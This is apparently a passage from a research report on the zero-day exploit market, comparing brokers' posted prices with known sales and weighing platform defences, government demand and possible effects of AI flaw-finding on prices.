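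| Sep 2023 | Operation Zero | $20M | $20M | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $7M | $5M | $3M (phone), $1.5M (desktop) | $3.5M | $5M | $1M | $500K |
| Mar 2025 | Operation Zero | – | – | – | – | $4M (Telegram) | – | – |
| Aug 2025 | Operation Zero | $2.5M | $2.5M | – | – | – | – | – |
| Aug 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions | $20M | $20M | – | – | – | – | – |
| Jul 2026 | IRIS C2 | Up to $7M for any platform | – | – | – | – | – | – |

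Sources conflict on three of these prices. Security Affairs' *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods* put the 2015 iPhone price at $150,000. The compilation's $500,000 is more likely, because Zerodium ran a temporary $1 million offer for iPhone exploits around then. The compilation lists a $2 million Android price for January 2019, but The Daily Swig's *Zerodium revamps exploit bounty payouts* described the zero-click Android category as new that September, so the table leaves that cell blank. For web servers in January 2019, the table uses SecurityWeek's $500,000 rather than the compilation's $250,000.

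The record also covers China poorly. TrendAI found an archived price list from Nvwa, a Chinese programme active in 2020, but recent regulatory changes have pushed most such programmes out of public view.

### When each list last changed

Zerodium kept the same top prices from September 2019 until it closed more than five years later, while Crowdfense more than doubled its own top price. The last known version of Zerodium's list, which TrendAI reproduced in 2026, has the same maximums for Android, the iPhone, messaging apps, Windows and Chrome as in September 2019. ForkLog's *The zero-day market* argues that by the mid-2020s Zerodium's offers no longer looked attractive next to those of richer rivals.

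Crowdfense's list dates from 2024. TrendAI checked the company's site on 4 April 2026, and its phone and browser prices match those the press reported two years earlier. ForkLog also gave $7 million for the iPhone and $5 million for Android as current prices in 2026. The highest mobile price TrendAI lists is $7 million. Crowdfense may have withdrawn its $9 million offer for a text-message chain, or TrendAI may have left it out.

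The known Crowdfense price lists date from 2018, 2019 and 2024, so they would not show it if the price of an iPhone exploit chain had doubled in 2021 and then halved in 2023.

### How fast the top prices rose

Crowdfense's top iPhone price rose from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million in 2024, an increase of about 18% a year ((7/3)^(1/5) − 1). Measured from Zerodium's $2 million in 2019 to the same $7 million, the increase is about 28% a year ((7/2)^(1/5) − 1).

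The second figure is higher because the calculation switches from Zerodium to Crowdfense partway through. In 2019 Crowdfense was already offering one and a half times as much as Zerodium for an iPhone exploit, and the calculation counts that difference as growth. Spread over five years, the difference adds about 8% a year (1.5^(1/5) ≈ 1.084), which accounts for the gap between the two figures (1.185 × 1.084 ≈ 1.28). The 18% is the better estimate because it follows one broker and one type of exploit.

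Growth rates calculated across brokers depend heavily on which offers are compared. The increase from Zerodium's $2 million offer in September 2019 to Operation Zero's $20 million offer in September 2023 works out to 78% a year. If the endpoint is instead Operation Zero's $2.5 million offer in August 2025, the rate is about 4%.

Even the 18% depends on the dates chosen. Crowdfense was already offering $3 million in April 2018, and starting then gives 15% a year. Extending that period to April 2026, when the price was still $7 million, gives 11%. Inflation accounts for about 4 points of the original 18%. All these rates also average out a price rise that appears in the public record as a single jump at some point between 2019 and 2024.

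Crowdfense's budget doubled from $15 million in 2019 to $30 million in 2024, but its top price rose faster. The budget could have bought five iPhone chains at the full price in 2019 and four in 2024.

The increase also varied a lot between targets. The next table shows how Crowdfense's maximum prices changed. The 2024 price for messaging apps comes from SC Media, and the desktop Chrome price comes from TrendAI's 2026 copy of the list.

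| Target | 2019 | 2024 list | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-click attack through a messaging app | $1.5M | $5M | 27% |
| Zero-click iPhone chain | $3M | $7M | 18% |
| Zero-click Android chain | $3M | $5M | 11% |
| iPhone chain through Safari | $2.5M | $3.5M | 7% |
| Chrome on a desktop computer | $1.5M | $1.5M | 0% |

The messaging figures may not be fully comparable, because the 2019 entry might have covered only the first stage of an attack. Even so, phones and messaging apps clearly account for the growth. Zerodium offered $1 million for a zero-click Windows attack in January 2019, and Crowdfense offered the same in April 2026. Both companies offered $500,000 for attacks on the Apache and IIS web servers. These comparisons also switch brokers, but Crowdfense offered more than Zerodium in 2019, so the switch is more likely to hide a fall in prices than a rise. After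 inflation, the offers for Windows and web servers lost roughly a fifth of their value.

Desktop and server prices had already stalled in Crowdfense's 2024 offers, before AI models were finding flaws in large numbers. AI therefore doesn't explain why the stall began, even if prices were still flat in 2026.

Some targets have no price history. In 2024 Crowdfense extended its programme to business software, among other things, according to Security Affairs. By 2026 it was offering $50,000 to $100,000 for attacks on most routers and firewalls, which TrendAI considers far too little for the access such attacks give to an organisation's network. The list also includes products from Ivanti and F5, whose equipment sits at the edge of many corporate networks, but gives no prices for them.

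*Characterising 0-Day Exploit Brokers*, a 2022 paper by Dellago, Simpson and Woods, gives a much higher growth figure of about 44% a year. The compilation quotes this figure without the products or years it covers, next to a table of prices from 2007 to 2024. In that table, the iPhone price rose by an average of 32% a year from the top of the Forbes range in 2012 to Crowdfense's offer in 2024, and the Android price, which started much lower, rose by about 45%.

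Zerodium's price list alone can produce the paper's figure of 44% a year. Its top iPhone price rose from $500,000 in November 2015 to $2 million in September 2019, which works out at that rate. The match may be a coincidence, since the paper could have averaged many products. If the period ends in mid-2022, when the paper came out, the same increase is only 23% a year, because Zerodium had stopped raising its offer.

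Zerodium was also expanding quickly in those years. Its reported monthly spending rose from $400,000–$600,000 around 2015 to $1–3 million around 2019. A rate of 44% is believable for a new broker outbidding its rivals for talent, but it would be a poor forecast for the whole market.

### When Zerodium cut its prices

Nearly all the price changes in these lists are increases. Apart from Operation Zero's reduction of its $20 million offer, the clearest cuts are two by Zerodium, both to its prices for iPhone exploits.

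On 3 September 2019, Zerodium announced its $2.5 million Android price and lowered its offer for a one-click iPhone chain with persistence from $1.5 million to $1 million. It also halved its offer for a one-click iMessage exploit without persistence, to $500,000. It raised its price for a zero-click WhatsApp attack from $1 million to $1.5 million and did not change its desktop and server prices. Zerodium attributed the iPhone cut to "market trends" in its announcement, which Paganini (2019) reproduced. In MacSurfer's report, Bekrar described a market flooded with iPhone exploits, some of which Zerodium had turned away.

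The timing surprised some people because Google had revealed a few days earlier that attackers were hacking iPhones in bulk through booby-trapped websites, using 14 flaws in five chains, according to CyberScoop's *Zero-day broker*. The security researcher Dean Pierce said that exposing so many exploits should have made the remaining ones more expensive. He wondered whether demand had fallen because spyware companies such as NSO Group could no longer sell to Saudi Arabia, though he doubted that one customer could move prices so much. A general fall in demand would probably have lowered zero-click prices as well, but Zerodium raised those for messaging apps, so a glut of one-click exploits explains the pattern better.

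Evidence for a glut grew eight months later, in May 2020, when Zerodium said it would stop buying three kinds of iPhone exploit for two to three months "due to a high number of submissions related to these vectors", according to SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Expects iOS Exploit Prices to Drop as It Announces Surplus*. These exploits were for running code through Safari, escaping the sandbox and gaining deeper control of the phone, which are roughly the stages of the DarkSword attack. Zerodium also expected prices to fall for one-click chains without persistence.

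Bekrar told CyberScoop that the price of a Safari exploit with a sandbox escape had dropped from $500,000 to $200,000 for the previous two months and was now $0, "as we don't want them anymore".

He told SecurityWeek this was probably because more researchers were studying the iPhone and because public jailbreaks, which remove Apple's restrictions from a phone, were helping them take its software apart and find bugs faster. Other researchers suggested to CyberScoop that Apple had drawn people in by opening its bounty programme to the public, and that some then took their findings elsewhere because Apple was difficult to deal with.

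The jailbreaks are the closest thing in the price record to a test of how AI might affect prices. A freely available tool made research easier, submissions rose, and a broker cut its price within months.

Android submissions stayed stable, according to Bekrar, and Zerodium's website still offered $2.5 million for the best Android chain. A broker short of money or customers would have had reason to cut its Android offers too. SecurityWeek also found others in the trade who said iPhone prices were dropping. Still, most of what is known about the glut comes from Bekrar, whose company would gain if sellers believed their exploits were worth less. The pause is stronger evidence of a glut than a price cut alone would have been, because a broker that refuses to buy risks losing good exploits to its competitors.

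Zerodium kept its top offer at $2 million for a zero-click iPhone chain with persistence, so someone who tracked only that figure would have missed the glut. Bekrar's explanation was that only the difficulty of achieving persistence and the iPhone's signature check on memory addresses kept its security "from going to zero". Outsiders also appear to have learned of the cut to $200,000 only about two months later, when Zerodium announced the pause.

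The glut had no lasting effect on posted prices. Zerodium's last known price list still included the $2 million offer. By 2024, Crowdfense was offering $2.5 million to $3.5 million for a full one-click chain through Safari. Zerodium had refused to buy the parts of such a chain four years earlier.

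## How posted prices differ from the money paid

A posted price is the most a broker says it will pay for an exploit that meets all its conditions, such as exclusivity and reliability on the newest version of the product. Many working exploits fail at least one condition and sell for less.

Brokers also publish prices to get attention. Max Smeets told Tech Monitor that they have "beautiful price lists" but that it's hard to know what they really pay. Brokers want researchers to think they have plenty of money and governments to think they have plenty to sell. A high posted price encourages both beliefs, and the broker pays nothing until somebody brings it the exploit. In 2022, Zerodium said that the discoverer of a Microsoft Office flaw called Follina could have sold it for $250,000, but the details were already public, so nobody could hold Zerodium to the offer.

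### Which figures to trust

*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* ranks sources of public price figures by reliability. Court records are at the top, followed by leaked contracts and invoices, government disclosures, and news stories that name their sources and have run in several outlets. Stories from a single outlet with anonymous sources rank lower, followed by brokers' price lists, asking prices on criminal forums, and industry estimates such as the 2012 Forbes chart. The paper counts only the top four as evidence of a sale.

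Even the best sources on the money paid have gaps. Court papers give sums that prosecutors must be able to defend, but they often leave out which product the exploit attacked. Government disclosures tend to cover whole surveillance systems. Mexico's government said it had spent $61 million on NSO Group's spyware over 31 contracts, but that figure doesn't show what NSO paid for the exploits in the spyware.

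Leaked emails record negotiations as well as sales, and the two are easy to confuse. For example, the compilation, which AI research agents put together, lists a $95,000 Windows exploit as a confirmed purchase by Hacking Team, which apparently never bought it.

### What Hacking Team paid

Tsyrklevich traced that deal through the company's emails. In December 2013 Hacking Team began negotiating with a broker called Vulnerabilities Brokerage International, which asked $150,000 for exclusive rights, then lowered its price to $95,000, including its commission. The emails tailed off before testing began, and the broker's later catalogues still offered the exploit. The sale probably fell through, so the 37% discount reflects what the broker offered rather than what a buyer paid.

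Hacking Team paid the Russian freelancer Vitaliy Toropov $45,000 for a Flash exploit in October 2013, $40,000 for another in January 2014 and $39,000 for a third in April 2015. He was free to sell all three to other customers. Hacking Team also bought an Adobe Reader exploit through Netragard for $80,500, down from an asking price of $100,000.

For everyday software, the first public price list was roughly in line with these market prices. In November 2015, four months after the leak, Zerodium offered up to $80,000 for an Adobe Reader exploit, and the same for a Flash exploit that also escaped the sandbox. The comparison is inexact because Hacking Team's $80,500 included Netragard's cut, while Zerodium's offer was to researchers.

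Zerodium's posted price of $500,000 for an iPhone exploit was probably too low. Shortly before Zerodium offered it, Netragard's founder, Adriel Desautels, told Hacking Team that an exclusive iPhone exploit could cost more than $1 million. Desautels had trouble getting any, because the people who wrote them often had their own buyers and so had little need for a broker or its price list. Vupen, the French exploit company, told Hacking Team that it kept its iPhone exploits for certain customers.

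The contract terms mattered as much as the price. Toropov replaced the third exploit for free under his warranty, so Hacking Team got two exploits for at most $39,000, or $19,500 each. The headline price had fallen by only $1,000 since his previous sale 15 months earlier, but the price per exploit had halved. This was bad luck for Toropov rather than a change in the market. Still, a broker that demanded longer warranties from every seller would also pay less per exploit, without changing its price list.

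### Two phone deals in 2016

In March 2016 the FBI paid Azimuth Security, a small Australian company, $900,000 for a tool to unlock an iPhone 5C that had belonged to one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. According to 9to5Mac's summary of a Washington Post investigation, Azimuth's founder, Mark Dowd, already had one exploit. His colleague David Wang added two more and wrote software that tried every possible passcode without triggering the phone's automatic erasure. The FBI tested the tool before paying.

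The Post's text, reposted as *The little company that broke into a Terrorists iPhone 5C*, cites Senator Dianne Feinstein's May 2017 remarks as its source for the price. Techdirt's *Small Australian Company Cracked The San Bernardino Shooter's IPhone For The FBI* (2021) gives a range of $900,000 to $1.3 million.

The tool the FBI bought from Azimuth was built for one iPhone model and required physical possession of the phone. Zerodium was then offering researchers up to $500,000 for a remote attack on an iPhone, which is far more useful. The FBI paid nearly twice that amount, probably because it was in a public court fight with Apple over this particular phone. Few buyers are in that position, so the price is better evidence of the FBI's urgency than of the going rate.

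The other deal involved Project Raven, a hacking operation that former US intelligence staff ran for the United Arab Emirates. According to the American court filing, as quoted by Vice, an American company agreed in the first half of 2016 to supply a zero-click phone exploit and some others for about $750,000. The Emirati side then wired about $1.3 million. The quoted passage doesn't include a reason for the difference, which may have paid for further exploits or support.

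AppleInsider's *US company tied to iPhone hacking tool deployed by UAE in 2016*, citing MIT Technology Review, named the seller as Accuvant and reported that it had sold the same iMessage exploit to several companies. The $750,000 was therefore one customer's payment, and Accuvant may have earned several times as much from the exploit.

### Peter Williams and the $20 million offer

L3Harris, an American defence contractor, bought Azimuth in 2018 and merged it with another Australian firm to form Trenchant, which makes exploits for the United States and its close allies. Peter Williams, who became Trenchant's general manager, stole eight of its tools between 2022 and 2025 and sold them to the Russian broker Operation Zero. His prosecution produced the most detailed public record of what a broker pays.

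*Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, by Kim Zetter of Zero Day, describes the separate contracts that the executive, Williams, signed for each tool under the name John Taylor. He began negotiating the first, for about $240,000, in April 2022. He signed one for $2 million in December 2023 and another for $500,000 in June 2025, with $300,000 due first and two further payments of $100,000 each. In one case he also agreed to at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. The contracts were worth more than $4 million in total, and he received more than $1.3 million in upfront payments.

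The compilation divides $1.3 million by eight to get about $162,000 per exploit. It compares this with the $20 million that Operation Zero advertised in September 2023 for a full attack on a phone, and concludes that the advertised price was 124 times the real one. It calls this gap the most important data point in exploit pricing. I don't think the comparison is valid, because the two figures measure different things.

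The $1.3 million covers only the upfront payments. The contracts promised an average of about $500,000 a tool, but that average is misleading because one $2 million contract accounts for half the total. The three contracts with known values come to $2.74 million, which leaves an average of roughly $250,000 for the other five.

The goods also differed. Operation Zero's $20 million was for a complete zero-click chain. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* describes what Williams sold as "cyber-exploit components". The DarkSword attack needed five exploits for any one phone, so Williams's eight components might make up one or two chains, or parts of several. Nobody has publicly identified the tools he sold or the products they targeted.

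Williams also had little bargaining power because he was selling stolen tools under a false name and couldn't openly shop around. He told the FBI that just two of the eight tools were worth about $35 million to Trenchant, which could have sold them legally to several governments. Prosecutors asked for that sum in restitution, and the judge ordered him to pay the companies $10 million, according to Zero Day.

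The court papers allow two closer comparisons, and in both the broker promised at least what it had advertised. Williams's first contract, at about $240,000, exceeded the $200,000 maximum that Operation Zero was then offering. The court document describes the $2 million contract as "consistent with a public bug bounty" that the broker had advertised three months earlier.

A contract can promise more than the seller receives, though. Of the $1.3 million, $300,000 came from the June 2025 contract. If the remaining $1 million was close to everything else he received, the $2 million contract paid at most about half its value up front, and probably less.

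The compilation also gives a rule of thumb that brokers pay 30% to 70% of their advertised maximums. That may be right, but testing it would take many pairs of posted and paid prices for the same kind of exploit from the same broker. The Williams case provides two such pairs, and neither fits the rule if the promised sums are treated as the prices paid.

Operation Zero cut its posted price from $20 million to $2.5 million in August 2025, a fall of 87.5%. The cut more likely corrected an advertisement than followed a collapse in the market, because there is no public evidence that anyone received anything near $20 million, and the compilation describes the $20 million offer as a marketing announcement. Had it been a real price, the cut would be a dramatic signal, especially as AI was getting better at finding flaws at the time.

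The start-up that offered $20 million that same month adds little support for the figure, because its offer was probably not independent of Operation Zero's. When the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, it also named a broker called Advance Security Solutions, almost certainly the same start-up, and said that the man who ran it had assisted Operation Zero's founder, Sergey Zelenyuk.

### Commissions and repeat sales

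Brokers also take a commission, so the researcher receives less than the customer pays. Commissions in the compilation are about 15% to 17%. In 2012 a broker known as the Grugq took 15% of a $250,000 iPhone exploit sale, which left the developer with $212,500.

An exploit can pass through several brokers before it reaches the customer. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* draws on interviews with brokers and people from exploit companies in late 2025. Several said that each broker in a chain adds 10% to 15%. After three such markups, the customer pays 33% to 52% more than the first broker did. An exploit that cost the first broker $7 million would cost the customer between $9.3 million and $10.6 million. It isn't clear whether public price lists include any of this markup.

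Resellers of finished spyware can add more to the price. NSO sold its Pegasus system to a reseller for $5.5 million, and the reseller charged Ghana's communications authority $8 million, a markup of 45%.

Commissions of this size can't explain a tenfold gap between posted and paid prices. Repeat sales could explain a large gap, but in the opposite direction from the one people usually expect, with the broker paying the researcher more than any one customer pays for the exploit. Around 2011 the American company Endgame sold a package of 25 zero-days a year for $2.5 million, or $100,000 each. If ten customers had bought the same package, each exploit would have brought in $1 million. A broker with that many customers could pay a researcher $500,000 for an exploit, five times what each customer paid.

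People interviewed for *Mythical Beasts* said that buyers all want attacks on the same few targets, which tempts brokers to sell one exploit to several vendors. Posted prices might therefore rise because brokers have found more customers, even if exploits have become no harder to write.

Sellers can't control who uses their code after they sell it. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* reports that Williams learned a broker in South Korea was using code he had sold to Operation Zero. He later sold Operation Zero at least one more tool.

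### Exploits that escape

Sometimes an exploit reaches new users without any sale. Two of the Flash exploits that Toropov supplied to Hacking Team stayed secret until the 2015 leak, one of them for 18 months. Trend Micro's *Hackers-for-Hire Hacked, Exploit Kits Get Updated with Leaked Zero-Day* reported that criminals soon added a leaked exploit to exploit kits, which are ready-made packages for attacking web users. In eWeek's *Hacking Team Leak Could Lead to Policies Curtailing Security Research*, Kymberlee Price of the bounty company Bugcrowd said that attackers had previously made limited use of the exploits and were now using them "extensively". Attacks increased because the exploits had become free, and broker prices would not have predicted the increase.

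On 7 July 2026, Magnet Forensics, which makes phone-unlocking tools for police, sued a former contractor and the Spanish company Paradigm Shift over another alleged leak. 9to5Mac's *New lawsuit alleges unpatchable Apple chip exploit was developed using stolen trade* (2026) reports that Paradigm Shift had published an attack on the start-up code in Apple's A12 and A13 chips. Magnet claims that the contractor worked on the same attack for Magnet and that Paradigm Shift's version derives from it. A judge ordered Paradigm Shift to take the write-up down on 21 July, according to Cult of Mac's *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline*.

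The reporting on the case gives no price or sale terms for the exploit. NDTV Profit's *IPhone Hacking Firm Sues Ex-Worker Over Alleged Theft Of Secrets* says only that Magnet told the court that publication had reduced the flaw's value to its customers. Apple can't repair the affected chips with a software update, so the attack will keep working on those phones, but Magnet lost the ability to charge for something others couldn't offer.

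Magnet wants compensation, so it may eventually have to put a value on the exploit, but the public may not see the figure. Trenchant and L3Harris gave the court sealed documents estimating what Williams had cost them.

### The sales that became public

The table compares the main sales with the nearest posted price. The "paid" column mixes money that customers spent with money that a broker promised to a seller, and the exploits sold rarely match those in the posted prices exactly.

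| Sale | Date | Price | Nearest posted price | Price became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash exploits, Toropov to Hacking Team | 2013–2015 | $39,000–$45,000 each, not exclusive | $80,000, exclusive and with a sandbox escape (Zerodium, Nov 2015) | July 2015 |
| Adobe Reader exploit, Netragard to Hacking Team | 2014 | $80,500 | $80,000 (Zerodium, Nov 2015) | July 2015 |
| iPhone 5C unlocking tool, Azimuth to the FBI | March 2016 | $900,000 | $500,000 for a remote attack (Zerodium) | May 2017 |
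| Zero-click phone exploit and others, to the UAE | 2016 | About $750,000 agreed | $500,000 for a remote iPhone attack (Zerodium) | 2021 |
| Williams's first tool, to Operation Zero | From April 2022 | About $240,000 promised | $200,000 (Operation Zero) | By February 2026 |
| Williams's most expensive known tool, to Operation Zero | December 2023 | $2 million promised | A matching offer (Operation Zero, Sep 2023) | By February 2026 |

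None of these sales shows a broker paying a small fraction of its posted price for the same thing. But six sales in a decade are a small sample, and an unrepresentative one, because the public learns about a deal when its secrecy fails, through a hack, a prosecution or a politician's remark. Hacking Team was a second-rate customer that the best sellers avoided, the FBI was desperate, and Williams was a thief. Ordinary sales between careful researchers and brokers hardly appear, and neither do sales to Chinese buyers.

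The prices actually paid can also take years to become public. The public learned of the Emirati price about five years after the deal, and of Williams's first contract more than three years after he began negotiating it. If AI had halved what brokers paid in early 2026, a similar court case might not reveal it until 2030.

### What a price list could miss

A broker can pay less without changing its posted prices, as Zerodium did with Safari exploits in 2020. It could also reject more submissions on technical grounds, which would reduce what researchers earn but leave the advertised maximum unchanged.

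Brokers' price lists don't cover exploits obtained without a broker. Hacking Team thought that companies such as Vupen bought most of their exploits and passed on the cost, so it looked for researchers to hire. It hired Eugene Ching, from Singapore, for about $60,000 a year and paid him a bonus of about $20,000 when he delivered a Windows exploit. If AI made such arrangements more common, more exploits would be produced without ever having a price.

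Posted prices are also a poor guide to what the parts of an exploit chain sell for. The best-known offers are for complete attacks on phones, while Williams sold components. AI might make one component much cheaper, such as the exploit that escapes a browser's sandbox, while another stayed scarce enough to keep the price of the whole chain from falling.

Price rises are easier to see than price cuts. A broker that wants more iPhone exploits has to advertise a higher price so that researchers know about it. A broker with too many can privately offer sellers less, while leaving the old maximum on its website to attract the rare exploit worth that much. If AI made exploits scarcer, perhaps because defenders were fixing flaws faster, price lists would probably show it fairly soon, but they would be much slower to show a glut.

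## Other causes of price changes: platform defences, government demand and brokers' own business

Crowdfense more than doubled its top iPhone price between 2019 and 2024, before AI models were finding large numbers of flaws. Exploit sellers usually say prices rise because phones get harder to attack. Government demand and the state of a broker's own business also affect prices, and any of these causes could hide an effect of AI or be mistaken for one.

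### Defences on phones and browsers

A defence can add a stage to an attack, as Safari's sandbox did for the DarkSword attackers, or make a whole class of flaw hard to use anywhere in the phone. Memory tagging is the most important recent defence of the second type. Many exploits make a program use memory it shouldn't touch, such as a block it has already given up. A processor with memory tagging labels each small block of memory with one of 16 tags, and every pointer (the address a program uses to find a block) also carries a tag. If the tags differ, the processor stops the program. Google's Pixel phones have had the feature since 2023, but users generally have to turn it on. Apple's version, Memory Integrity Enforcement, came with the iPhone 17 in 2025 and is on by default.

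An attacker who has to guess a tag will be right about once in 16 tries, and a wrong guess crashes the program and may leave a record. An attack that needs two guesses would work about once in 256 tries. No broker would pay millions for such an unreliable exploit, so the seller has to find a flaw that avoids the tag check, which takes longer.

Each extra stage also makes a chain less reliable. If five exploits each work 95% of the time, the chain works 77% of the time. For the chain to work 95% of the time, each exploit has to work 99% of the time.

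Extra stages also shorten a chain's life, because the chain stops working when any part fails. At the RAND study's death rate of 14.5% a year for a single exploit, a chain of five whose flaws die independently has a death rate of 72.5% a year and lasts about 1.4 years on average. For the government in the earlier example, the single exploit would be worth $5.1 million and the chain $1.3 million. Sellers can often repair a chain by replacing the dead part, so real chains should do better than this, though the repairs cost money.

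A new defence raises sellers' costs and lowers the most buyers will pay, but it can still raise the price by reducing competition. If two researchers are undercutting each other and the defence breaks one researcher's exploit chain, the other can charge nearly the buyer's maximum.

### Did prices rise because targets got harder?

*Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), an Atlantic Council study, gives the fullest account of how the trade itself explains price changes. It draws on interviews with about thirty people from exploit companies, government and security research, who said that an exploit for a widely used product now takes six to 18 months of full-time work, compared with days or weeks in the early 2000s. At the salary RAND used, that is $105,000 to $315,000 of labour, compared with RAND's estimate of $30,000. Five such exploits would cost $0.5 million to $1.6 million,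 before counting failed attempts.

The work has become much more expensive. It is less certain that this drove up prices, because DeSombre Bernsen's sources for that claim were three founders of companies that do this work, and sellers benefit when customers believe exploits are hard to make.

In September 2019, Zerodium's top Android price overtook its top iPhone price for the first time. *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019), by CERT-EU, the computer security team for the EU's institutions, suggested that Android's security might be improving faster than the iPhone's, and that the release of Android 10 had probably contributed. Google released Android 10 on the day Zerodium announced its new prices. This explanation is plausible for Android, although part of the jump came from Zerodium adding a new category for zero-click attacks. It doesn't explain why Zerodium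 cut its one-click iPhone prices on the same day, a change that fits a glut of exploits better.

Later evidence also suggests that new exploits continued to appear. MacRumors' *This iOS Exploit Kit Has 23 Attacks* (2026) describes Coruna, a kit that Google's researchers first saw in February 2025, when a spyware vendor's customer was using it. A Russian espionage group and Chinese criminals used it later. Its 23 exploits cover iPhone software from iOS 13.0 to iOS 17.2.1, which Apple released between September 2019 and December 2023. The kit could therefore attack several generations of iPhone software from the years when Crowdfense raised its offer. Nobody has published what the exploits cost, and some may have been n-days when the kit's makers added them.

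Some iPhone hacking tools have leaked online, where anyone can use them against phones that run older software, according to *Apple made strides with iOS 26 security* (2026). Apple has meanwhile introduced memory-safe code for its newest models. As a result, an attack on an old iPhone may cost nothing, while the posted price for an attack on the newest one goes up.

### Lockdown Mode and the November 2026 jailbreak

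Apple's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting introduced in 2022, mainly disables features that attackers use. It blocks most types of message attachment, turns off some complex web technologies and stops FaceTime calls from strangers. An attacker whose exploit depends on one of those features needs another way to attack the device.

Lockdown Mode worked well for several years. In March 2026 Apple said it knew of no successful attack by commercial spyware on a device in Lockdown Mode, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026). Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had confirmed at least two cases in which the setting blocked spyware. Google's researchers had found spyware that stopped its attack when it detected Lockdown Mode, apparently to avoid leaving traces. A vendor that uses one exploit chain against hundreds of phones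 has good reason to skip a target if a failed attempt could expose the chain.

Apple's Lockdown Mode makes an ordinary exploit chain worth less to a buyer whose targets use it, and a chain that bypasses it worth more. Apple recommends the setting to people who think a sophisticated attacker may target them, many of whom are the people governments most want to hack.

On 3 November 2026 Calif, a California security company, posted a video of a jailbroken iPhone 18 Pro with Lockdown Mode on. The attack began when the phone's user accepted a malicious PDF over AirDrop, Apple's system for sending files between nearby devices. The phone stayed jailbroken after an update to iOS 27.2, but Appleosophy's *Can Lockdown Mode still protect your iPhone?* (2026) says it's unclear whether the attack works on a phone that already runs that version. Every iPhone since the iPhone 17 has had memory tagging,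 so the attack presumably defeated or avoided it too, though Calif hasn't said how.

Calif's jailbreak of an iPhone in Lockdown Mode falls well short of the attacks at the top of brokers' lists, because the victim has to accept a file. An exploit that survives an update is much rarer and more valuable. Brokers won't get to price Calif's exploit, because Calif reports the flaws it finds to Apple. It had already jailbroken an iPhone Duo and an iPhone 18 and shared the details only with Apple, according to Cybernews' *Apple’s Lockdown Mode faces fresh scrutiny after iPhone jailbreak video*. BGR's *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode* reported in a follow-up that Apple hadn't commented, though it had released iOS 27.2.1, which may contain a fix. When Apple fixes the flaws, any broker or government that also held them will lose the use of them and have to buy replacements.

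### What American agencies pay for

American agencies place a high priority on avoiding detection. A zero-day is the stealthiest way into a device because defenders don't know to look for it, but a failed attempt can leave suspicious traces. Many agencies therefore have outside testers measure how often an exploit fails before they buy it. The testing costs money and takes time, during which the product's maker may find the flaw. Some agencies lack the staff to turn a single exploit into a usable tool, so they buy complete systems.

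The rules also favour large defence contractors. A company that wants to sell directly needs audited accounts and often security clearances, which foreigners generally can't hold, so small firms and foreign researchers sell through middlemen. A former official in the White House's cyber office told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who doesn't know the going rate might sell a good bug for $100,000, and that the customer might pay $750,000 to $1 million for it. Brokers who each added 15% would have to resell the exploit 15 times to reach $750,000, so someone along the way must be adding much more than that or doing a lot of extra work. When the government pays more, researchers' pay and brokers' listed prices may not rise.

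Agencies pay extra for exclusivity too. Sellers said some agencies object when a supplier sells the same exploit to another part of the government, and some suppliers won't sell even unrelated exploits to a second agency for fear of upsetting the first. Agencies rarely buy jointly because moving money between them takes too long. Two agencies that need the same access may therefore pay for two exploit chains, which raises demand without giving the United States any new capability.

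Budgets limit how far government demand can push prices up. DeSombre Bernsen reports that exploit prices have been rising while budgets stagnate. An agency with $21 million a year could buy seven exploit chains at $3 million each but only three at $7 million. Some agencies used to buy a company's whole catalogue to hide which exploit they wanted, and she thinks higher prices are probably making that less common.

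Disclosure rules probably also lower what government agencies will pay for an exploit, because the chance of disclosure shortens its expected life. When the government buys an individual exploit, officials from several agencies decide whether to keep the flaw secret or report it to the product's maker for repair, unless the buyer gets a waiver for an urgent security need.

### How China buys

The Chinese system produces lower prices. Even city and provincial police bureaus buy hacking services from local companies, and one company, iSoon, listed more than fifty government clients on its website. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees said the government underpays these companies, and she concludes that it uses its position as the dominant buyer to hold prices down.

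The Chinese government gets many flaws without buying them. Since 2021, Chinese law has required software companies operating in the country to report vulnerabilities to the government within 48 hours. After an engineer at Alibaba reported a serious flaw in the widely used program Log4j to its American maintainers, regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba for six months.

China gets more use out of each flaw too, because its services worry less about exposure. According to DeSombre Bernsen, elite teams use a zero-day first, and the government passes it to less skilled groups once others have discovered it. In early 2021 several Chinese groups were using a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange mail server before Microsoft released a patch on 2 March, and mass exploitation began the next day.

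By the earlier formula, this tolerance is worth more when exploits are short-lived. Suppose access is worth $1 million a year while the exploit is secret and $300,000 in the year after discovery. At a death rate of 95%, the extra year raises the exploit's value by about 28%, from $1 million to $1.28 million. At a death rate of 15%, it adds only about 4%. A government that doesn't mind detection therefore loses less when exploits are short-lived, and should value them more highly than an American agency would. Chinese companies still seem to sell at low prices, because they have few other customers.

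Public price lists show little of this. TrendAI found that the defunct Chinese programme Nvwa paid much less for attacks on routers, firewalls and similar equipment than for attacks on phones and computers. Chinese groups have still often used flaws in such equipment, so low prices for these attacks don't mean low demand.

China has also tried to keep its researchers' work at home by effectively banning them, in 2018, from travelling to foreign hacking contests. Chinese entries at Pwn2Own, the best-known contest, fell to zero. The ban probably had only a minor influence on brokers' prices. A smaller supply of exploits outside China should have raised them, but within two years Zerodium was refusing iPhone exploits because it had too many. Chinese researchers also kept working with Western companies, and filed 27% of the reports to the bounty programmes of Apple, Android and Microsoft between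 2017 and 2023.

### War and trade restrictions

War can raise demand suddenly. Operation Zero raised its top advertised offer a hundredfold in 2023, the second year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It publicly presents itself as a reseller to customers that include the Russian government, according to the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). Its contracts with Peter Williams are better evidence than the advertised price. The $2 million contract from December 2023 was worth about eight times the first, from 2022. The tools may have differed in quality, but the broker was willing to commit much more money by then.

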